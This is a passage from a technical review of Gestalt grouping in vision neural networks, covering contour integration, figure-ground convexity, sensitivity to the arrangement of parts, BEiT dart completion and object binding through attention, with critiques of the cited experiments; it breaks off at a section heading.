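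Newer architectures did no better without fine-tuning. The best layer of a frozen ResNet-50 reached about 69 per cent and that of a vision transformer 58 per cent. But the transformer probe read only the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image for classification, so the patch embeddings may contain more information. *I Walk the Line* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It measured the attention between one patch on the outline of a blob and its neighbours as the patch was moved in and out of line. Some heads in pretrained transformers, mostly in the first four layers, responded strongly when the outline was continuous. However, these heads only have to compare touching patches, so they may not link the Gabor patches in a path, which are separated by gaps.

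### Limiting the receptive fields

To find out why AlexNet could learn the task, Doshi and colleagues built four variants, called PinholeNets, with the same number of layers and filters but much smaller receptive fields. The table gives each network's receptive field width in the last convolutional layer, its ImageNet accuracy, and its accuracy at detecting contours after fine-tuning from that layer.

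| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Contour detection (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| PinholeNet P31 | 31 | 54.5 | 61.8 |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 | 53.9 | 70.7 |
| AlexNet, half the training | 195 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| AlexNet | 195 | about 56 | 88.8 |

The half-trained AlexNet was worse at naming objects than two of the PinholeNets but far better at finding contours, so general ability does not explain the difference in finding contours. The PinholeNets also confirm that a network can name objects fairly well with hardly any information about how distant parts of an outline relate.

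Neighbouring patches on the path were about 32 pixels apart, so a receptive field of 11 or 17 pixels can hold at most one of them. Reading from a later layer that received input from the whole image barely helped the two networks with these small fields. It did help the two with wider fields, but they still performed worse than AlexNet. Doshi and colleagues conclude that receptive fields need to grow progressively from layer to layer. They suggest that early layers detect a few patches that happen to line up, and later layers, which receive input from more of the image, discard the accidental alignments until only the full contour is left. The network would then not need a separate detector for every possible contour, a requirement that had made a feedforward solution seem impossible.

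The experiment supports the claim that the fields must become large enough more strongly than the claim that they must grow gradually. AlexNet's fields differ from those of the PinholeNets in final size as well as growth, and the PinholeNets also lack AlexNet's pooling operations. The jump of nearly nine points between P31 and P33, whose fields differ by only two pixels, suggests that something besides final size matters. A network whose fields went from small to very large in a single layer would test gradual growth more directly.

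### The bias towards gentle curves

The contours that a network detects most easily may not be the ones that people detect most easily. Doshi and colleagues showed people 1,000 pairs of images, one with a path and one without, for half a second each, and asked which contained the path. The path turned by 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees from one patch to the next. The main analysis used 78 of the 108 people tested, and including everyone hardly changed the results. For each pair, the researchers compared the percentage of people who answered correctly with the difference in the network's "contour present" output between the two images.

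The network fine-tuned on a wide range of curves correlated only weakly with people ($r$ = 0.19). It was too good at sharp bends, which people often miss. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 more copies, each on a single turn angle between 0 and 30 degrees. Training on turns of about 20 degrees gave the best match, with a correlation of 0.77, although the researchers had expected straight paths to do so. Because people disagree with each other, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.79. Fine-tuning on turns of 60 and 75 degrees produced correlations of −0.49 and −0.63.

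The match is impressive because the network was not trained on human responses. But the researchers chose the 20-degree network from the series because it agreed best with people. The correlation also pools all five amounts of turn, so some of it must come from both people and the network getting worse as the path bends more. Correlations within each amount of turn would show whether the network also predicts which of two equally curved paths people find harder.

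Doshi and colleagues point out that neighbouring edges in natural images often differ in orientation by about 20 degrees, so people may have acquired such a bias by adapting to the curves they see most often. But AlexNet was trained on over a million photographs and still needed the bias to be added by hand. Either ImageNet photographs are a poor sample of natural scenes, or training a network to name objects does too little to make it learn from the contours in them.

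### How far the feedforward results answer the argument

Detecting a path of 12 patches does not require recurrence, lateral connections or feedback, since a trained AlexNet has none of these and does the task well. Doshi and colleagues make a similar point about uncrowding. A small offset between two vertical lines is harder to see when a shape surrounds them, but easier again when more copies of the shape are added on either side, presumably because the shapes group with each other. Other researchers had argued that feedforward networks could not reproduce this effect. After fine-tuning, VGG19 reproduced it clearly in only about two of eight training runs. This refutes the claim that feedforward networks cannot do it, but suggests that training does not reliably produce the effect.

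Doshi's network detects whether there is an aligned path anywhere in the image, while Pathfinder is a tracing task, in which a network determines whether two particular points lie on the same path. A network could detect a path by adding up evidence of alignment, without representing which patches belong together. Evidence on tracing by feedforward networks still comes mainly from Linsley and colleagues, whose successful feedforward networks needed far more parameters.

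Neither study shows that a feedforward network can handle longer paths than those it trained on. Linsley and colleagues trained separately for each length, and Doshi and colleagues always used 12 patches. A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, whereas a recurrent network could in principle run for more steps on longer paths. Earlier work also gives reason for caution about generalisation. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), Funke and colleagues predicted that networks would struggle to tell closed contours from open ones. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), the fine-tuned ResNet-50 in the Funke study did well on familiar kinds of images but generalised extremely poorly.

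The results also leave open how the human brain joins fragments into contours. Half a second is long enough for signals to pass back and forth in the cortex, and Doshi and colleagues say their findings do not contradict the evidence for lateral connections and feedback. They suggest that these connections strengthen the responses to aligned elements and that later areas assemble the contour.

Recurrence may also explain how some networks join fragments without being trained on contours. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The model joins aligned Gabor patches into continuous lines, which the researchers explain by a recurrent spreading mechanism like the one proposed for the cortex. As with the feedback models of illusory contours, training a network to produce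 images favors filling gaps in a way that training a classifier does not.

### Recognising objects from fragments

Gabor displays contain only a path, but Lonnqvist and colleagues studied contour integration in pictures of everyday objects, replacing each picture with fragments placed along the object's contours. The fragments were either short line segments that followed the contour or round spots, which have no direction. The densest pictures had as many fragments as would fit without overlapping, and the researchers reduced the number in steps to 12 per cent of the maximum.

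Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 12 categories, such as banana, boot and lamp. Half saw the segments and half saw the spots. The researchers tested 1,038 models. If a model could already sort images into the ImageNet categories, they mapped its answers to the 12 categories without further training. They also fitted a linear readout to each model's second-to-last layer, using 120 fragmented pictures of other objects.

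Human accuracy followed the curve $0.29 \ln x - 0.51$, where $x$ is the percentage of fragments shown. The table gives the accuracies implied by this curve and by the corresponding curves for the pretrained models, with segments and spots combined. Chance accuracy is 8 per cent.

| | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 21 | 52 | 83 |
| Models with a fitted readout | 25 | 35 | 44 |
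| Models without one | 7 | 11 | 15 |

People gain much more from extra fragments than the models do. Lonnqvist and colleagues write that most models barely exceeded chance, but their curves support this only for models without a fitted readout. Models with a fitted readout did about as well as people when fragments were fewest, perhaps because the readout had been trained on fragmented pictures and the people had not. Some models also did much better than the average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came close to human accuracy with no extra training.

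People were clearly more accurate with segments than with spots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference, measured in percentage points, the integration bias. Models also showed the bias, though it was weaker on average. Models trained on more images tended to have a larger bias (correlation 0.59), across training sets of about 500 to 5 billion images. The researchers conclude from this that models learn contour integration from data and do not need it built into their architecture.

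Differences in accuracy could produce part of this correlation. A model that scores 10 per cent with spots and 12 with segments has a bias of 2 points, while one that scores 50 and 60 has a bias of 10, although segments raise accuracy by a fifth in both. Accuracy rose strongly with training-set size ($r$ = 0.81), so the bias would tend to rise too. Comparing models that score equally well on spots would remove this problem. The models with the largest training sets were also trained in different ways, such as by image-text matching. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 models on sets of controlled size, but the largest of these had about 14 million images, far fewer than 5 billion.

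A model could also show an advantage for segments without joining them. Each segment gives the local direction of the outline, and a classifier could use a list of positions and directions without relating any segment to the next. A control could turn every segment to lie across the outline, as in the ladder displays. Each segment would still indicate the outline's direction, but neighbouring segments would no longer continue each other. If a model lost its advantage on these pictures even after its readout had trained on them, that would be stronger evidence that it uses good continuation.

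### Contour integration and shape bias

Lonnqvist and colleagues also claim that contour integration leads to shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. An observer with a shape bias would classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture.

Researchers tested the claim by training ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs, either alone or together with fragmented versions of the same pictures. Adding the fragmented pictures gave the networks an integration bias and raised their shape bias above that of a ResNet-50 trained on images with textures altered to encourage shape bias. The networks trained with fragments became slightly worse at recognising full-colour objects.

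The experiment shows that this training caused the shape bias, but not that contour integration did. Adding only the directionless spots raised shape bias above that of the ResNet-50 and produced much the same gain as training with directional fragments. People can join spots along an outline into a contour, but the experiment measured integration by the extra benefit of direction, which the spots lack.

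The baseline was also not quite fair, because the network trained on photographs alone used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) from all the others. A further control largely deals with this. Networks trained on photographs and complete contour drawings used the same optimiser as those trained on fragments, yet gained little or no shape bias. The control also shows that training on outlines does not always have the same effect as training on fragments.

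A simpler explanation is that fragments remove local detail. In a complete drawing, a network can recognise a small stretch of line, such as the curve of a handle. A few spots or segments give it much less local information, so it has to use their overall arrangement, and this reliance on arrangement may carry over to images where shape and texture conflict. Training on segments that keep their positions along the outline but are rotated at random would help to decide between the explanations. If shape bias rose just as much, the alignment of the fragments could not be the cause.

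## Figure and ground and the preference for convex shapes

Joining fragments into a contour doesn't show which side the object is on. Every edge in Rubin's drawing is complete, yet people can see either a vase or two faces. Psychologists say the contour between two regions belongs to one of them, and call this border ownership. According to Peterson, Mojica and colleagues (2017), the border gives a shape only to the region that owns it, which is why the other region looks shapeless.

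### Convexity in human vision

People tend to see a border as belonging to the region that bulges outwards. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by showing ten people textured strips divided into regions of matched size, so that no region could become the figure just by being smaller. The observers saw convex regions as figure on 87 per cent of trials and enclosed regions on 92 per cent. They saw symmetric regions as figure on only 66.5 per cent, which was not reliably above chance. Position does not explain the preference, because the region they judged always lay just below the point they were looking at, and ambiguous regions in the same place produced no reliable bias.

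The researchers also recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys. On average, neurons in the primary visual cortex responded slightly more to a convex region than to a concave one. The texture inside their receptive fields was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the surrounding layout. A test of a network could likewise compare activations for one unchanged patch while the shapes around it change.

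The 87 per cent result applies to strips in which convex and concave regions alternate. In *Inhibitory competition in figure-ground perception*, Peterson and Salvagio found only a weak convexity bias with a single edge. The bias grew as they added edges, but only when the concave regions were all the same colour. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual*, the sixteen control participants chose between a left and a right region and picked the convex one 55.7 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above chance. A network with a weak convexity preference for a single edge might therefore behave much as people do.

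Tanrıkulu and Singh (2024), in *Everyone knows what convexity is*, note that vision scientists have used the word "convex" for decades without a unified formal definition. In geometry, a region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. But psychologists often call a region convex if each of its parts bulges outwards, even when there are dents between the parts.

### Colour maps of a masked autoencoder

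Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, looked for figure-ground organization and several grouping laws inside a transformer trained as a masked autoencoder. They found the principal components of one attention head's activation vectors for all the patches. They then coloured each patch, using its positions along the first three components as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar positions get similar colours. They used the same components for every image, so the colours can be compared between images.

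For convexity, Li and colleagues used only the first principal component. Suppose a layer has two units, and four patches have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2), (6, 6) and (7, 7). The mean is (4, 4) and all the variation lies along the diagonal, so the first component is the direction (0.71, 0.71). Measured from the mean, the patches' positions along it are −4.2, −2.8, 2.8 and 4.2. The opposite direction describes the variation equally well but reverses every sign, so the choice of sign is arbitrary. Li and colleagues interpreted the sign using photographs, in which objects had negative values and backgrounds had positive ones.

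The Kanizsa maps have the best control. A triangle appeared in the map when the notched discs lined up, but not when the researchers turned them out of alignment. The discs hardly changed, so the colours must depend on their arrangement. Unlike Kim and colleagues' closure score, the maps also show where in the image the activations differ. However, a vision transformer of this size has 144 attention heads, and some might produce a triangle by chance. Choosing the head on photographs and then testing it on new Kanizsa figures would rule this out.

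The evidence for good continuation comes from one dotted curve. Patches along the curve had similar colours whether they contained a dot or a blank stretch between dots. For proximity, there is one display of squares in two clusters, each with its own colour. Neither display has a comparison like the turned discs. Nearby patches tend to have similar activations anyway, so a blank patch between two dots might match them even if the dots did not lie on a smooth curve. The two clusters of squares might likewise differ in colour because they are in different places. Scattering the dots at the same spacing, or filling the gap between the clusters with more squares, would test these explanations. (Reading such maps by eye carries further risks of its own.)

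Three displays support a preference for convexity, because the convex region had the values associated with objects and the concave region had those associated with backgrounds. But the convex regions included half of a face and a man in the centre of the picture, so familiarity and position may have favoured them too. Researchers who test people usually avoid such confounds. In *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, for example, the convex regions were black in half the displays and white in the rest, and lay equally often on either side of the central border.

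Li and colleagues varied the surroundings by adding margins to the three displays. Figure and ground stayed the same in two of them and swapped in the third. The researchers interpret the swap as dynamic spatial reasoning and say that it matches human tendencies. A simpler possible explanation is that the margin enclosed a region that had previously run to the edge of the picture, and enclosure is itself a strong cue.

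### Separating objects from backgrounds in photographs

Li and colleagues tested figure and ground more broadly on 1,495 photographs from PASCAL, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. They calculated a single first component for all the photographs and plotted its values separately for objects and backgrounds. The two distributions were clearly separate in the transformer. They were also clearly separate in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that had also been trained as a masked autoencoder, so the separation does not require attention.

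The result is impressive because the principal component analysis used no labels showing where the objects were. The difference between figure and ground was the largest source of variation in the layer. But photographers tend to put objects near the centre, and the plots don't show how much of the separation comes from position.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 transformers and supplies much of the missing control. The researchers trained linear probes to label patches of photographs as figure or ground, then applied them, without retraining, to artificial images. Some of these images kept the outlines from the photographs but filled them with random textures and colours. Others showed random shapes surrounded by background, or a single curved edge with a convex region on one side. The researchers chose the sizes and positions of the regions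 to make simple rules, such as picking the region nearest the centre, as unreliable as possible.

The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes labelled correctly for the larger version of each model. The "best simple rule" uses only the position or area of the regions. The last column shows how well a new probe did when trained on the kind of image in that row.

| Test images | MAE | BEiT | Best simple rule | MAE, new probe |
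| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 98.1 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 98.1 |
| Photographs with random textures | 94.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
| Surrounded shapes | 93.1 | 95.6 | 72.1 | 99.6 |
| Convex against concave | 62.2 | 65.9 | 55.0 | 93.9 |
| Symmetric against asymmetric | 50.2 | 51.4 | 52.3 | 79.4 |

The researchers take the second row as evidence that the models use shape, but a rule based on area does almost as well there. The third row is better evidence, because no simple rule does nearly as well on it. It also makes enclosure a plausible reason for the swap that Li and colleagues saw when they added a margin.

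The models favour convex regions, but only modestly. The highest score among the 25 was 73 per cent, from the large version of BEiT-3. A new probe could tell convex from concave regions in the masked autoencoder 94 per cent of the time, so the layer contains the information, but the direction that separates objects from backgrounds in photographs reflects little of it. People's preference is also weak when there is only one edge, although the human and model percentages are not directly comparable because people chose between whole regions and the probes labelled patches.

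None of this tests border ownership itself. The probes labelled the inside of each region, and the researchers left out every patch that a border crossed. A direct test would keep the piece of border within a patch identical, change the distant parts of the shape so that the figure lies on one side or the other, and check whether a probe can identify the figure's side. Labelling patches as figure also doesn't show which of them belong to the same object, and masked autoencoders represent that rather weakly.

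A network may not need elaborate organization to judge which side of a contour is the figure in photographs. In *Local figure–ground cues are valid for natural images*, Fowlkes, Martin and Malik (2007) fitted a simple model to natural images so that it could make this judgment from the shapes of contours. The model could perform as well as people who also saw little of the surrounding scene.

### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

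Li and colleagues proposed that all the Gestalt effects depend on relating distant parts of an image. They devised the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT) to measure this ability. An observer sees a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, and has to pick the odd one out.

A program makes each scrambled version from random noise. It adjusts the noise until its activations in VGG have the same Gram matrices as those of the photograph. The entry for filters $i$ and $j$ in a layer is

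$$G_{ij} = \sum_p A_i(p)\,A_j(p),$$

where $A_i(p)$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur. Scrambling a picture of an owl, for instance, might leave feathers and pieces of eye scattered across the frame.

A network's answer is the image whose final activation vector is furthest on average from the other two, measured by one minus cosine similarity. Suppose the photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the two scrambled versions, and they have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The photograph's average distance is then 0.45, against 0.30 and 0.35 for the others, so the network's answer is correct.

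Thirty-two people completed 16,800 trials. They saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and had another 1.2 seconds to respond. A catch trial followed every ten trials and showed a photograph, its mirror image and one scrambled picture, so that people could not succeed by always looking for an intact photograph. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the test and gives the average human score from the same number of people and trials. The table combines results from both studies. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

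| Observer | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| People | 85.5 |
| Transformer trained as a masked autoencoder | 93.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained to classify | 69.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained to classify images with altered textures | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt, trained to classify | 62.1 |
| The same, with sparse activations | 88.1 |
| ConvNeXt, masked autoencoder then trained to classify | 69.8 |
| The same, with sparse activations | 94.6 |

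Training on altered textures is a standard way to give a network a shape bias, but it lowered ResNet-50's score here. Wen and colleagues conclude that a network can stop relying on texture without becoming sensitive to the overall arrangement. The network might instead rely on small details of shape, such as an eye.

Further training on classification lowered the score regardless of the kind of pretraining. In transformers trained to classify from the start, heads in the early layers scored close to 100 per cent, but scores fell in deeper layers. In masked autoencoders they hardly fell, probably because a masked autoencoder must predict pixels at particular places, whereas a classifier can discard the position of a wing once it has identified a bird. A low score at the last layer therefore does not rule out good organization in earlier layers.

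To restore sensitivity, Li and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in each channel, typically the top 20 per cent, and set the rest to zero. The gains are large, but the researchers used different proportions in six blocks of the ConvNeXt pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which suggests that they searched for settings that worked. The evidence would be stronger if they had chosen the settings on separate images. They also measured the recovery only with DiSRT, so it is unknown whether sparse activations would restore sensitivity to a Kanizsa triangle or a preference for convex regions.

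Li and colleagues regard DiSRT as a test of something the Gestalt laws require, not as a direct test of the laws, and they call the link between the two correlational. A network might also pass the test without detecting arrangement. The synthesis program may leave marks that both scrambled images share, and the network could pick the photograph because it lacks them. The catch trials don't rule this out, since the odd one out in those trials is the scrambled picture, which the same marks could identify. The near-perfect scores in early layers fit this explanation, although attention can also compare distant patches from the first layer. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the score depends on learning.

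A later experiment goes beyond correlation by changing the training images. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) continued training two copies of a masked autoencoder, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on scrambled versions that kept textures and some coarse form. They then hid one arm of a cross. A network could fill the gap with a straight edge, which continues the nearby lines, or restore the arm, which makes the cross symmetric.

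The network that continued training on photographs produced completions closer to the restored arm (average squared error 0.073) than to the straight edge (0.269). Training on scrambled images reversed the preference, with errors of 0.247 for the arm and 0.007 for the straight edge. This is good evidence that the arrangement of objects in the training images helps maintain completions based on the whole shape. However, the experiment used only one network of each kind. Both had also already learned from photographs, so the results don't show how the preference first arose.

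### The notch in a dart

In their dart experiment, Arnold and Gröbner tested whether BEiT would complete a partly hidden figure as a convex shape or a concave one. A dart is a four-sided figure like an arrowhead, with a notch in its base. They generated 10,000 images of black darts on white, varying the position, orientation, size and angles. The convex hull $H(S)$ of a dart $S$ is the smallest convex shape that contains it, which is a triangle, and the notch is the difference $H(S) \setminus S$. The researchers hid the patches that covered the notch and had BEiT predict them.

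For the hidden patch, BEiT usually predicted a code for black, which would fill the notch, rather than a code for white, which would keep it.

To find which parts of the network favoured black, Arnold and Gröbner used logit attribution. A logit is the score a network gives to a possible answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. In a transformer, the embedding of a patch is a running total, to which each attention head adds a vector. The final scores depend on this total, so one can ask how much each vector contributed. For a component $c$ that adds the vector $o_c$, the attribution is

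$$\text{Attribution}(c) = (o_c^\top W)_{\text{figure}} - (o_c^\top W)_{\text{ground}}.$$

The matrix $W$ has one column for each code, and the dot product of $o_c$ with a column is the component's contribution to the score of that code. "Figure" refers to the codes for black and "ground" to those for white. In an invented example, $o_c$ is (2, 1), the column for black is (1, 0.5) and the column for white is (0, 1). The component adds 2.5 to the score for black and 1 to the score for white. Its attribution is the difference, 1.5, so it favours filling the notch. If the attribution were negative, the component would favour keeping the notch.

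The running total showed almost no preference until the last layer, where it moved towards black by very different amounts for different darts. One head in the first layer, L0H9, consistently favoured black, while L9H6, in the tenth layer, favoured white. L0H9's contribution was too small to decide the outcome directly, so Arnold and Gröbner suggest that it introduces an early bias that later layers build on.

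They tested this with activation scaling, which multiplies a head's output by a constant $\alpha$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. An $\alpha$ of 1 changes nothing and an $\alpha$ of 0 removes the head. They used a standard measure of similarity between distributions to compare BEiT's predicted probabilities with those for an ideal triangle and an ideal dart. The predictions were closer to the triangle when L0H9 was at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.3$ they were closer to the dart, and the notch appeared in the reconstructions.

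### Whether one head controls the preference

The intervention shows that L0H9 affects the completion, even though its direct contribution is small. Attribution measures only what a head adds to the final scores, not its effect on later heads, and a head in the first layer can affect all of them. One could test the proposed early bias by scaling L0H9 while holding the later heads at their original values. If the notch then stayed filled, L0H9 would have to affect the completion through those later heads.

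It is less clear that the head favours convexity, because in these images the convex completion is always black and the concave one always white. A head that made black more likely everywhere, or that copied the colour of nearby patches, would have the same positive attribution, and turning it down would also make white more likely. Testing white darts on a black background would separate these possibilities. Another check would be to hide a patch in the middle of a solid black square. If scaling L0H9 made BEiT predict white there too, the effect would not depend on notches.

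General damage to the network is another possible cause. Later layers were trained with the normal output of the first layer, so weakening any first-layer head, including L0H9, might disrupt them. If the damage only made BEiT less certain, its predictions should have become about equally similar to the triangle and the dart. They moved past that point, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But a damaged network might also default to predicting white, the background colour. The missing results for the other heads, which Arnold and Gröbner scaled by values from −2 to 2, would help determine whether general damage was the cause.

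Results from the masked autoencoder suggest that completion can depend on many heads. Li and colleagues (2026) hid one segment of a contour and ranked the 128 heads of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the pixels, by how much they contributed. Switching off the top head raised the reconstruction error from 0.056 to 0.060. Switching off the top 32 raised it to 0.081, almost the same as disrupting the contour itself. They also ranked the heads by their effect on the accuracy of Kanizsa boundaries, and the top 16 for that task included none of the top 16 for contours. Two random sets of 16 would share only two heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, but it gives no sign that a few heads serve grouping in general. This was a different model doing a different task, so BEiT could still have one unusually influential head.

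Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested one model with one family of artificial shapes, and the cross shows why other models and shapes could give different results. The masked autoencoder restored the missing arm, although filling the gap with a straight edge would have left a T, which has two inward corners rather than the cross's four. Symmetry can apparently outweigh convexity in such a model, but a dart with a hidden notch may not provide equally strong grounds for restoring the notch. BEiT hides whole patches, so the mask can also cover the notch's edges, leaving little visible evidence of it.

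The dart task also differs from human convexity experiments, in which people see the whole border and judge which side owns it. In the dart task, the black shape is the figure whether BEiT fills the notch or keeps it, and only the position of the border changes. Arnold and Gröbner therefore measured a preference for completing shapes convexly, which is closer to closure than to border ownership. In the probe results, which address border ownership more directly, BEiT's preference for the convex side was small.

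## How image patches are grouped into objects

Object binding requires a network to record which patches belong to the same object. A network could label every patch of two overlapping deer as figure without recording which deer each patch belongs to. In a vision transformer, attention is the only step that passes information between patches, so any grouping of patches into objects has to use it.

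### Attention and grouping by similarity

An attention head multiplies each patch embedding $x$ by one learned matrix to produce a query and by another to produce a key. The match score for patch $i$ receiving information from patch $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the two matrices were the same, similar patches would generally score highly with each other. Each patch would then take in most information from the patches it already resembled and move towards them, much as like elements group together under the similarity law.

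Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that attention in vision transformers groups image patches and has little to do with human attention. They compare each layer to one step of relaxation labelling, a technique from the 1970s that gives every location in an image a provisional interpretation and revises it to fit compatible interpretations elsewhere.

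One study tested several families of transformer on images with four rows of shapes, in which alternate rows differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. The study's grouping index for a channel is $|A_1 - A_2|/(A_1 + A_2)$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of the attention step for the two kinds of shape. In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The output was also higher for the shapes than for the background, but this difference fell steeply with depth, so the later layers increasingly mixed figure with ground.

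An index above 0 shows that the two kinds of shape receive different information, but a head in which every patch attended only to itself could also produce an index above 0. If a channel carries 0.8 for red patches and 0.2 for blue ones, the index is 0.6 even though no patch has received anything from another. The index also can't be negative, so random variation pushes its average above 0. Displays of identical shapes would provide a measure of this bias. A more direct test would measure how much of a red shape's attention goes to the other red shapes.

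Attention only partly resembles the similarity law, because the query and key matrices differ. For example, if the query matrix leaves a two-number embedding unchanged and the key matrix swaps the two numbers, a patch with the embedding (1, 0) gets a score of 1 with a dissimilar patch, (0, 1), and 0 with an identical one. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that early layers in many vision transformers attend more to similar patches, but they note that attending to dissimilar patches can supply context. Scores can also depend on the patches' positions, so *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each embedding into a positional part and a content part before analysing the scores.

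Attention could in principle combine similarity and proximity as people do. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of their scores, so the log of the ratio between two weights is the difference between their scores. If each score were the sum of a content term and a distance term, similarity and proximity would add in the log odds, as they do when people look at dot lattices. But scores can also contain terms that depend on content and distance together. A term based on distance across the patch grid also would not by itself reproduce the dot-lattice law, in which only the ratio of distances matters.

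In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy between dot-product attention and the laws of similarity and proximity. Mehrani and Tsotsos are more cautious and conclude that transformers group only by similarity, while symmetry and proximity seem problematic. They also found that the attention output of most models did no better than chance at locating an odd item in a grid, such as one of a different colour or size, although people notice such an item almost at once.

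### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, collected human judgments of real objects to compare with models. They showed 72 students photographs with one dot on a central object and another dot 3 or 6 degrees away, and asked whether both dots were on the same object. Same-object and different-object pairs were equally far apart, so students could not infer the answer from distance. They answered 90 per cent of trials correctly. They were quickest when the dots were close together on one object and slower when the dots were further apart on it. Distance had little effect on their speed when the dots were on different objects.

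These times suggest that attention spreads gradually through an object from the central dot. The researchers modeled this process with a region that starts as the patch under the central dot. At each step, the model adds adjoining patches whose vectors are similar enough to those already in the region, and then lowers the similarity required. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps needed to reach the second dot. With DINOv2 features, the predictions correlated with the students' average times at 0.25, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for two convolutional networks. Unlike people, the model took longer when dots on different objects were farther apart.

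In a follow-up, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that the average times of two random halves of the students correlate at only 0.42, so a correlation of 0.25 is better than it looks. They also trained a small readout on about 30,000 other pairs to judge from the embeddings of two patches whether they were on the same object. Half of the test pairs were, so guessing would score 50 per cent. DINOv3, the most recent of the DINO models tested, reached 91.9 per cent, while two transformers of the same size trained to classify reached 70.6 and 72.2 per cent.

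When the researchers trained the readout to predict reaction times instead, DINOv3 again did best, with a correlation of 0.83 after dividing by the 0.42 ceiling. This is weaker evidence of human-like grouping than the accuracy figures, because a reaction time may depend on one patch alone. People are slower, for instance, when a dot lies near an object's edge or on a narrow part. The models kept the same ranking with a linear readout. If this readout also received the two embeddings placed end to end, it could only add a number computed from one patch to a number computed from the other. It could not check whether the two patches matched, so its predictions would have come from properties of each patch separately.

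A training experiment provides better evidence that relations between patches matter. Adeli and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of four classifiers so that the similarities among all the patches of an image matched those in DINOv3. Same-object accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points, and for the two transformers the correlation with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Training the classifiers to copy DINOv3's summary vector for the whole image instead did not produce these gains. The similarities between patches therefore contain information that helps predict human judgments. But they determine almost everything about how DINOv3 represents the patches relative to one another, including by texture and category, so the gain may not come from information about objects specifically.

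### Probing for same-object pairs

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether a probe could decode from two patch embeddings that the patches belong to one object. (This is a different group from the one that drew colour maps of a masked autoencoder.) They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects and regions. For embeddings $x$ and $y$, the three main probes were

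$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & \sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b)\\
\text{diagonal quadratic:}\quad & \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b\Big)\\
\text{full quadratic:}\quad & \sigma(x^\top W y + b),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The diagonal probe multiplies each number in one embedding only by the corresponding number in the other, whereas the full probe can combine any two. Two further probes first assigned each patch to a category or to a particular object, and then compared the assignments.

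The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. In DINOv2-Large it reached 90.2 per cent about three-quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent, because most pairs came from different objects, so the probe on DINOv2-Large eliminated 64 per cent of that baseline's errors. The other DINOv2 models scored between 86.7 and 88.8 per cent, a transformer trained to classify scored 84.2 per cent, and CLIP scored 82.9 per cent. A masked autoencoder scored 76.3 per cent, which eliminated only 14 per cent of the baseline's errors.

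Li and colleagues conclude that the probe detects more than similarity, because it outperformed a probe based on the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. But the cosine probe was a weak baseline, because its only trainable parameter was a number, $b$, added to the similarity, and it couldn't rescale the similarity. About 27 per cent of pairs were on the same object, so if the average similarity were 0.3, training would set $b$ near −1.3 to get the average probability right. The probe would then classify a pair as "same" only if its similarity were above 1.3, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. It would classify nearly every pair as "different", however informative the similarities were.

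### Why products succeed where sums fail

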